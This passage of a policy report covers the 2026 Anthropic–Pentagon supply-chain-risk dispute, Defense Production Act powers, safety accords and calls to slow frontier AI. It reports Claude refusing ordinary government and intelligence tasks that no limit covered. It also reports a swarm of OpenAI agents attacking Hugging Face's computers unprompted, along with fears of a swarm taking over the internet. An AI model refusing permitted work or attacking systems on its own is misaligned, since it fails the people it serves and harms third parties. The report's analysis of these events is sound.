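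At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed to favour the Pentagon. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both points apply to every frontier model, including those the Pentagon was buying instead. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, was scathing about Hegseth's decision.

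Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider the designation, but the Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined the two cases.

### The ruling of 25 September

Katsas wrote the majority opinion for himself and Rao. He concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under FASCSA or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

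The central question was whether a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. Anthropic argued that FASCSA required a finding of malice, which Hegseth had not made. The majority disagreed, reading "otherwise manipulate" to cover any way of arranging, operating or controlling a product, which makes the supplier's motives irrelevant. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports this part of the opinion as quoted in Anthropic's later petition.

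The text partly supports the majority. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", and it replaced section 3252's "adversary" with "any person". But courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it, and sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction are all things a buyer would want to catch a supplier doing. If "manipulate" simply meant to arrange, operate or control a product, it would also cover what every honest supplier does before a sale.

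The majority then had to find that Anthropic could manipulate Claude. The government had by then dropped its claim that the company could do so on a deployed system. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This describes the technology accurately, but a new Claude model reaches a military system only if the Pentagon tests and accepts it, so this influence depends on the Pentagon's consent.

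The majority also cited occasions on which Claude had refused government tasks. Lin's order describes one from 2025, when the model declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not one adapted for government work, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Refusals are still an operational risk, whatever the supplier's motives, because an officer who needs an answer within minutes can't wait a week for a fix. But this argument applies to any model with safety training, and buyers can check for refusals in advance by testing the model on their own tasks.

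Anthropic's procedural complaint also failed, although FASCSA entitles a supplier to notice and 30 days to respond. The majority treated the shortcomings as harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The Pentagon's reaffirmation of the designation in June partly supports this. But by then the department had defended the designation in two courts for three months, which would have made it difficult to change its mind. An official who has not yet taken a public position may listen more carefully to a supplier's response.

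On speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted reasonably in response to Anthropic's refusal of its terms, and rejected the claim that it had retaliated against the company's views. The timing helps the government, because Hegseth issued his ultimatum on 24 February, two days before Dario Amodei's public statement. The ultimatum was about contract terms, and Hegseth did not ask Anthropic to stop talking to the press. If Anthropic had signed, he would probably have had no reason to act. But Michael, one of the government's own officials, wrote that the company's public statements were a reason for the designation, so the government cannot easily deny that motive.

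### The dissent and the case for a narrower reading

Henderson dissented, and Anthropic relies on her dissent in its request for a rehearing. The company itself argues for a narrower reading of FASCSA because Congress aimed the law at hostile foreign actors. On that reading, a disagreement over permitted uses belongs in contract negotiations, where a buyer can refuse terms it dislikes.

The majority's best answer is that Congress could have limited FASCSA to foreign adversaries, as it has limited other laws, but did not. A system that fails in combat is also equally dangerous to soldiers whether or not its maker intended the failure. But that argument goes too far if it makes every product defect a supply-chain risk, because the Pentagon already has ordinary tools for dealing with defective products, including testing, warranties and contract termination.

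### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different laws. Lin's judgment removes the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the other agencies' exclusion of Anthropic under the president's order. It does not affect the section 4713 designation, which only the D.C. Circuit can review. Together, the rulings allow civilian agencies to use Claude and defence contractors to use it in their civilian business, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own purchases and its contractors' work on those purchases.

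The rulings on the statutes are compatible, because "adversary" and "subvert" are narrower than "any person" and "manipulate". The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. Lin considered the president's and Hegseth's posts, which contained the harshest language and the broadest penalties. A government could retaliate through those posts and still have a proper reason for the narrower exclusion. But Lin also held that the formal section 3252 designation was retaliation, and Hegseth made it on the same day and in the same dispute as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld. Neither court has to follow the other, so the disagreement can last until a higher court resolves it.

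The D.C. Circuit's ruling is also hard to reconcile with its decision for Hesai. There, the court said it could not presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case found that an earlier chance would have made none. The reaffirmation in June may explain the difference. Winning on this point might gain Anthropic little, because the court sent Hesai's case back to the Pentagon but left the company on the list in the meantime.

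### Whether every supplier with limits is now exposed

CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the majority turned FASCSA into a law that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". This is close to right as a reading of the definition, at least for AI firms, because every developer trains its models, supplies new versions and builds in some refusals. If OpenAI does run its own filters on the Pentagon's classified systems, it has more power to "control" its product than Anthropic had.

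Even when the definition is met, an agency head must also find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work, and must inform Congress. These requirements gave Anthropic little protection. The majority accepted Hegseth's finding that immediate designation was the only reasonable option, although the company had offered to help replace Claude. All challenges to section 4713 decisions go to the D.C. Circuit, so a supplier cannot look for a more sympathetic court.

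The law therefore exposes many suppliers to exclusion, but the practical risk varies. A supplier whose limits the Pentagon has accepted is safe as long as the Pentagon still accepts them. The risk is greatest for a company with few allies in the administration that refuses a new demand when its model is already in use. A firm that has never sold to the Pentagon has no military revenue to lose, but an exclusion could still cost it sales to defence contractors. Even firms that don't expect to be designated a supply-chain risk may bargain more cautiously, because they know the Pentagon can do more than cancel a contract if they refuse.

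### Effects on contractors and on Anthropic

The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days for removing Claude. That period ended on 1 September, and the department said that month that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Lin's injunction did not halt the removal because the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout.

Contractors have had a harder task because they may not know everywhere they use Anthropic's models. MeriTalk describes the designation as a bar on using the models in defence contracts, but Claude might be inside a product that a contractor bought, or a programmer might have used it to write part of a system that the Pentagon already runs. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on such cases, and described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer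 warn that contractors who still rely on the models face legal risk and disrupted operations until Anthropic wins. A contractor that knowingly makes a false statement when it certifies its work as free of Claude can also face heavy damages under the False Claims Act. Many firms will find it safer to drop Claude everywhere than to keep military and civilian work apart, so Anthropic can lose business that the law does not cover.

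Before the courts ruled, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. That partner's contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year and was unrelated to defence.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made these forecasts while seeking an injunction, and they assumed that all the bans would apply, including the ones Lin suspended. According to CNA, Anthropic has since said that the blacklisting has cost it billions in lost business. It has not published figures that would let outsiders check this.

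The government pointed to reports of Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring. Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. But Anthropic grew while the section 4713 designation was in force, which suggests that this designation alone did limited damage to the business as a whole. It may have done more harm to the company's position in the defence market, where its rivals signed agreements during the year.

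### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had misread the definition, excused the Pentagon from FASCSA's notice requirements, departed from the court's precedents on due process, and ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

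Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the petition, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is difficult to accept because the ruling defines "manipulate" for every technology supplier to the federal government.

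The court had not ruled on the petition when the government replied. Full-court rehearings are rare. If the judges granted one, they would normally set aside the panel's judgment while they reconsidered the case, but the designation would remain in force unless they also suspended it. If they refused, Anthropic could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

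## Compelling a firm, and agreements that stand in for compulsion

The Pentagon shut Anthropic out by designating it a supply-chain risk. In February 2026, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. He never did so, and no court has had to decide whether he could. Most cooperation between AI firms and governments rests on agreements that the firms sign without being ordered to, though they know an order is possible.

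### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to get steel, aluminium and other scarce goods to arms factories first. Cecire (2025), in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*, counts it among the government's most significant tools for mobilising the civilian economy. It gives the president several powers over private companies.

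| Power | What it could mean for an AI firm | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Priority: a defence order goes ahead of other customers' orders | Military requests come first when computing power is short | Routine, including for software and IT services |
| Compelled acceptance: a company must take a defence contract | The firm has to sell its model to the Pentagon | Routine for goods a company already sells, largely untested beyond that |
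| Allocation: the president directs who gets materials, services and facilities | The firm reserves part of its data centres for the government | Very rare since the Korean War |
| Information: a company must answer questions about its business | The firm reports on its training runs and safety tests | Common in industry surveys |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system for priority orders, so the agency that licenses chip exports would also have a say in a dispute over an order for an AI model. The Act shields a company from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays in order to comply. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. A draft amendment of June 2026 on the House Rules Committee's website would raise the maximum fine to $100,000. Either fine would be small for a frontier AI firm, but its executives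 would take the prison term seriously.

### An Act that may lapse in December

The Act was still in force at the beginning of December 2026, but Congress has to renew most of it periodically. The last full extension ran to 30 September, and a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026) moved the date to 11 December. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Government funding also runs out on 11 December. In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) said Congress would probably pass a large year-end package, another short extension or a mixture of the two, but did not rule out a partial shutdown.

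A lapse would end all four powers in the table. A separate section on voluntary agreements between the government and industry would remain in force because it has no expiry date. The Pentagon could also still place compulsory orders under older wartime statutes, such as section 18 of the Selective Service Act. Section 18 covers articles and materials, terms that fit poorly with a model running on someone else's servers.

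### Reports on large training runs

President Biden was the first to apply the Act to frontier AI. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, he used its information-gathering power to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the data was mainly biological sequences. They had to report their training plans, their measures to protect the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. In 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

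Republicans had called the reporting duty overreach. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that Hegseth's threat went much further, because it probably relied on the powers to compel and allocate. He thinks Biden's order makes it harder for a company in Anthropic's position to argue that the Act does not reach AI at all, but that a duty to answer questions gives little support for a duty to hand over a product.

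### An order to deliver an existing model

A priority order has the firmest legal basis of the orders the government might give. It would get the Pentagon the same model as everyone else, only sooner. Rozenshtein calls this power well established. Under BIS's rules, a company that already supplies the product must normally accept such an order. It may refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

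Anthropic was selling Claude to the Pentagon and wanted to continue, so an order of this kind would have given Hegseth nothing new. It would matter more for a firm that decided to stop all military work. Such a firm might argue that it supplies only access to a model on its own servers, and that weights for a closed military network would be a different product. Anthropic could hardly have argued this, since Claude was already running on classified systems. A firm could also argue that a model it has built but not released is a different product from the one it sells.

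### An order to drop contractual limits

Hegseth probably had this in mind. The Pentagon would have received the same Claude, without the two exceptions for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

The government's lawyers would argue that changing the terms does not change the product, because the model's weights and abilities stay the same. The Act gives the president very broad power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic would reply that its limits are part of the service and that it offers no customer a Claude without them. BIS's rules help the company a little, because they let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

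Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein himself thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Anthropic's case is also weaker because it had already dropped most of its usual restrictions for the Pentagon, which makes the remaining ones look more like terms of sale than features of the product. But the allocation power has been used so little since the Korean War that a court would have few precedents to guide it. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges are wary of agencies that claim vast powers from unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had recently used it against Trump's emergency tariffs.

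An order like this would have given the Pentagon most of what it wanted, because almost all of Anthropic's limits on military use were contractual. Claude might still have refused some requests, but Anthropic would have had no grounds to object when Claude complied.

### An order to retrain the model

The government could order Anthropic to train out Claude's refusals, but that looks much more like a demand for a new product. Some federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe the Act lets them make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily produce. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military appeals court, disagrees because the law does not clearly state such a power. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that it "ought to be clearly stated in the law".

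The Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology, and the government could argue that retraining a model is a kind of development. Because the Act gives an express power to compel, the government would also be in a better position than the FBI was in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which gives courts only a general power to fill procedural gaps, and a magistrate judge in New York rejected its request. Even so, judges may hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

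Retraining also raises a free speech question. If a developer's choices about what its model will say are editorial choices, the government would be forcing the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends. In an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) treat the February threat as this kind of demand. They describe it as an attempt to make a private company redesign its product's safety architecture, and as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That reading assumes the most extreme of the possible orders, whereas Hegseth's stated demand was about contract terms.

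An order also faces a practical obstacle, because it binds the company but not its engineers, who can resign, and few outsiders could do the work as well. The government might do better to demand the weights and retrain the model itself. That would avoid making Anthropic say anything, but it would reopen the dispute over whether weights are a product the company supplies.

A company that received any of these orders would probably comply under protest to avoid prosecution, and within days ask a judge to suspend the order.

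### Essential product, untrustworthy maker

Amodei and Judge Lin both saw a conflict between threatening to compel the supply of Claude as essential and designating its maker a risk.

The two positions can be consistent, because a state may depend on a supplier it distrusts and want to force it to keep delivering while looking for another. Hegseth's announcement partly followed this logic, since it gave the Pentagon six months of continued service from Anthropic. But the argument fails for retraining. The government told the court that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a later version of Claude. If officials believed that, ordering the company to produce a new version against its will would have increased the risk of tampering.

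By 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat of compulsion and chosen exclusion instead, according to Lawfare. The threat also carried a political risk, because the government needs Congress to renew the Act every year or so. Experts told the Associated Press that using the Act this way would be unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes a warning from two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, that it would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind a strong Act.

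### Testing agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department. They agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to research risks jointly with it. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept the arrangement. The United Kingdom had set up its own institute in November 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute, it tests models from the same companies and has signed its own memorandums.

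Neither body has a statutory power to demand a model or stop a release. They offer firms skilled testers, some with access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no company has. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed, within one business day, two flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. A firm has good commercial reasons to want this help, but fewer to want tests that might delay a release. Under the memorandums, the firm decides what to do about bad results.

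### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

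1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. It will give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. It will have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. It will appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company deals with the problems.

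The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. In a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The Accord creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it provides for no common auditor or test method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, until the companies agree on standards, its own tests. The reports go to the company's board, not to the government or the public. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can remove the members of even an independent committee. The outside audit is still a real addition, because developers have otherwise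 been the main judges of their own safety work.

A broken promise could have some legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements, so a firm that falsely claimed in public to have an auditor would be taking a risk. Vague promises such as "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce this way.

The regular meetings also raise an antitrust problem, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. The Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if the government supervises the process. Trump invoked that section for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The Accord is a joint statement, not an agreement under that section,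 so companies could not count on the same protection if they used the meetings to plan a joint delay in releasing models.

### What makes the agreements hold

Voluntary promises have turned into legal duties before. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. Three months later President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require them to report their test results. A firm that signs a voluntary agreement today may face stricter requirements if it does badly.

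American officials also control things that the firms need. CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI's tests, also signed the June order against Anthropic and lifted it after the company made commitments about future models. Nvidia agreed to share its revenue from China with the government because it needed licences. Firms that sell to the government could lose contracts, and all the firms prefer an administration that will listen to their concerns about power supply, visas and foreign regulators.

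This makes the agreements more durable than their wording suggests, but it also changes their purpose. A company that keeps its word to stay on good terms with an administration has to satisfy that administration, whose demands may go well beyond safety. It also gives up a legal advantage, because it could challenge an order in court, but a judge has nothing to review if it agrees to a request. Baker similarly argued that the Defense Production Act can give officials enough leverage to get a result without using it.

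### Firms that declined

The consequences of refusing a government's request depend on what the government can take away from the firm. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of them, including OpenAI and Meta, had not yet given the British institute that access. The British government had no sanction to impose, so it relied on persuasion, which was more successful later.

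In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it said went beyond the law. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, which is binding, and show by other means that it does. The European Commission warned that companies that didn't sign the code could expect more questions.

Anthropic's refusal in February had far worse consequences for the company, although the Pentagon's terms were formally an offer that a supplier could decline. The administration says the June export order also followed a refusal. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and received no order.

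## When safety commitments and state demands conflict: the arguments

In February 2026 the American government punished Anthropic for keeping limits on Claude. In June it stopped Anthropic from offering a model that the company considered safe enough. The government wanted less restraint in the first case and more in the second. An argument about who should decide may work for one kind of conflict and fail for another, though people who make these arguments tend to treat such cases alike.

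| Conflict | Example from 2026 | What the firm wanted | What the state wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Anthropic's two exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Any lawful use |
| Trained refusals | Claude declining government tasks | Safety training that stays in the weights | A model that carries out lawful tasks reliably |
| Timing of a release | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Release with the firm's own safeguards | Delay, or a shorter list of customers |
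| Pausing or slowing | The September calls to slow down | Slower progress across the industry | To stay ahead of China |

### The case for the state

An elected government answers for the force it uses. If a strike kills civilians, Congress can question the defense secretary and voters can replace the president, but neither can replace Dario Amodei. Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael relied on this argument when they accused Anthropic of wanting control over the armed forces. Amodei accepts the premise, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic answers that its exceptions concern broad areas of use, not particular operations.

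A stronger answer to the democratic argument is that voters cannot hold the government accountable for uses of AI that it keeps secret. Congress also had not passed a law requiring suppliers to accept every lawful use. Hegseth set that condition himself, and the democratic argument would have been much stronger with such a law.

Some of the administration's opponents also distrust private power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power and questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself. Companies can change their limits for commercial reasons without asking anyone, as Google and OpenAI did when they relaxed their rules on military work. But calling a supplier's refusal a "veto" exaggerates its power, because the state can buy from another supplier. Anthropic came closest to a veto in early 2026, when the Pentagon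 had no easy substitute for Claude on its classified networks.

The state's third argument is that soldiers need predictable tools. According to ETV Bharat, the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted this argument, holding that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

This argument is stronger against trained refusals than against contract terms. An officer can read a written limit in advance and plan around it, but may discover a trained refusal only in the middle of a task. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the court record describes Claude refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. PJ Media is partisan, and the article names the wrong judge as the majority's author, so this detail needs some caution. If the report is right, Claude was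 refusing ordinary intelligence work that neither of Anthropic's exceptions covered, probably because safety training designed for public use also affected tasks that nobody meant to forbid.

The firm can reply that a refusal is visible to the officer. A model that accepts a task and gets it wrong may do more damage, because the officer has no warning. That is a good reason to keep some refusals, but not accidental ones, which Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to reduce.

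### The case for the firm

Anthropic's simplest argument is that a company may decline a sale. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon was equally free to choose its contractors, calling that choice its "prerogative". On this view, the two sides could have parted without either wronging the other.

The state can answer that this freedom shrinks as a product becomes essential. An electricity company generally cannot cut off a customer whose plans it dislikes, and wartime law can force a factory to fill military orders. Anthropic's offer of a gradual handover partly met this objection, since it would have spared the Pentagon a sudden loss of service, but it would not have removed the limits.

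Anthropic also claimed to know where its product was unreliable, and Amodei wrote that it would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". The Pentagon's best reply is that it tests weapons itself and knows far more than any supplier about the conditions in which it will use them. A maker that knows of a fault should warn the buyer, who can then decide. But civilians near a target would not receive that warning, and they have no say in whether the military takes the risk.

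The model's unreliability doesn't justify the other exception, for mass surveillance, because the worry there is that the model would do it well. Amodei instead argued that the law lags behind what AI can do with purchased data. The Pentagon gave an assurance, reported by the German broadcaster DW, that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. That doesn't rebut his argument, because an agency may lawfully analyse much of that data.

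A better reply is that changing the law is Congress's job. The 2024 bill to restrict such purchases did not pass the Senate, so a company that refuses the work is imposing a rule that Congress did not adopt. But the Senate did not decide that the practice is acceptable by failing to pass the bill. A supplier's limit is also a fairly modest intrusion on Congress's role, because it binds only the supplier's own product and can end when the law changes.

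The remaining argument is about concentrated power. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to use force or watch a population, and some of them refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. A government with reliable autonomous weapons would need fewer soldiers, and one with capable models would need fewer clerks and analysts. Amodei touched on this when he wrote that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops do.

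The argument is uncomfortable for AI firms because replacing soldiers with their models moves the power to refuse from many people to a few executives. Thousands of soldiers can each make up their own minds, whereas a company trains one pattern of refusals and copies it into every deployment. Anyone who fears concentrated power should therefore prefer to rely on a law that keeps people in the chain of command rather than on a supplier's policy. Until there is such a law, the supplier's policy may be the only obstacle, though a weak one if a rival will sell without the same restrictions.

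### Arms makers and professionals

Arms makers seldom restrict how their own government uses their weapons, for example by forbidding certain targets. If AI is a weapon like any other, Anthropic's limits on the use of its AI were unusual.

Two differences weaken the comparison between AI firms and arms makers. A bomb has a narrow purpose that the buyer knows when it signs, whereas a general-purpose model can both plan convoys and profile citizens, so its maker has more reason to ask how it will be used. Arms makers also rarely need to set their own limits because governments impose so many. An American manufacturer needs the US government's permission to sell a missile abroad, and the foreign buyer usually needs permission to pass it on.

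Drug makers are a closer match for AI firms. Several, including Pfizer in 2016, restricted distribution of their products to keep American prisons from using them in executions, even though executions were lawful in the states concerned. Some states turned to small pharmacies and secret suppliers, and Alabama adopted nitrogen gas. The refusals made the policy more expensive and difficult to carry out but did not stop it, and a single AI firm's refusal can probably achieve about the same.

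A comparison with doctors and lawyers is more favourable to the firm. A doctor may decline to take part in an execution, and a lawyer can often withdraw from a case. But a licensing body usually sets the rules for doing so, and a lawyer who withdraws must take reasonable steps to protect the client. AI firms have no licensing body and write their own rules. The comparison supports declining the work and Anthropic's offer of a smooth handover, but it gives less support to a firm that keeps the job and decides which parts of the work the client may have.

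### When the state wants a later release

In June, the two sides reversed positions. The government held back a model because it considered the model dangerous, and Anthropic objected that the danger was small.

The state has a better claim to decide here than in a dispute over its own purchases. A contract mostly concerns the buyer and the seller, whereas a public release can harm others who never agreed to it, such as a hospital whose computers are hacked. Governments routinely decide whether a drug or an aircraft is safe enough to sell. Anthropic accepted that principle but objected to the lack of a standard, evidence and a fair procedure.

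Anthropic's February claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also easier to believe than its June claim that Fable 5 was safe, because the first put its military business at risk while the second protected its revenue. The company's financial interest in such claims is a good reason for outside testing of releases, even if it was right both times.

### Promises that depend on rivals

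A firm can also restrain itself by delaying development. In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but it covers catastrophic risk in general rather than the terms of military contracts.

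In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the commitments to delay depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
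- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to keep up, but will not necessarily delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could take over everything that a big, first-rate research group does in a field such as weapons development or AI itself, or make such a group very much faster. The list also leaves out what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In that case Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections, publish reports on the risks and pursue its published safety goals, but it does not promise to stop.

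Anthropic argued that one company's pause could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The change was smaller than it appeared. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote in the earlier policy that let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They already doubted that the company would ever pause. The old promise also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly delay. They conclude that honesty about these limits is better than a promise nobody will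 keep, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments and publish nothing in return. They also note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

Conditional promises can be useful, and most arms control treaties depend on them. But parties to a treaty usually have an agreed way to check on each other, whereas Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead and whether its rivals are careful. If every firm promises to be careful only when the others are, they can all be reckless without anyone breaking a promise. Getting all of them to be careful takes outside inspection or a government that can bind them all.

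### The calls to slow down

Pressure for such coordination grew over the summer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI firms signed a letter in July on the need to be able to slow the technology's progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

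Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. The attack is clearer evidence of misbehaviour than of how soon such a swarm could exist.

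His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking alone, so in the essay, as in the February policy, slowing down depends on others.

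Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal. President Trump rejected it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's reason as "whoever wins AI wins". According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, he also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

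The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Amodei's plan need not bankrupt anyone, and a shared limit on the pace of development could protect the companies already in front. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. These incentives are a reason to let someone other than the leading companies write the limits, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary, especially as OpenAI, the company with the most embarrassing incident, had agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

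In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes more harshly that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence while setting a badly inadequate safety standard.

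### Whether a lead buys caution

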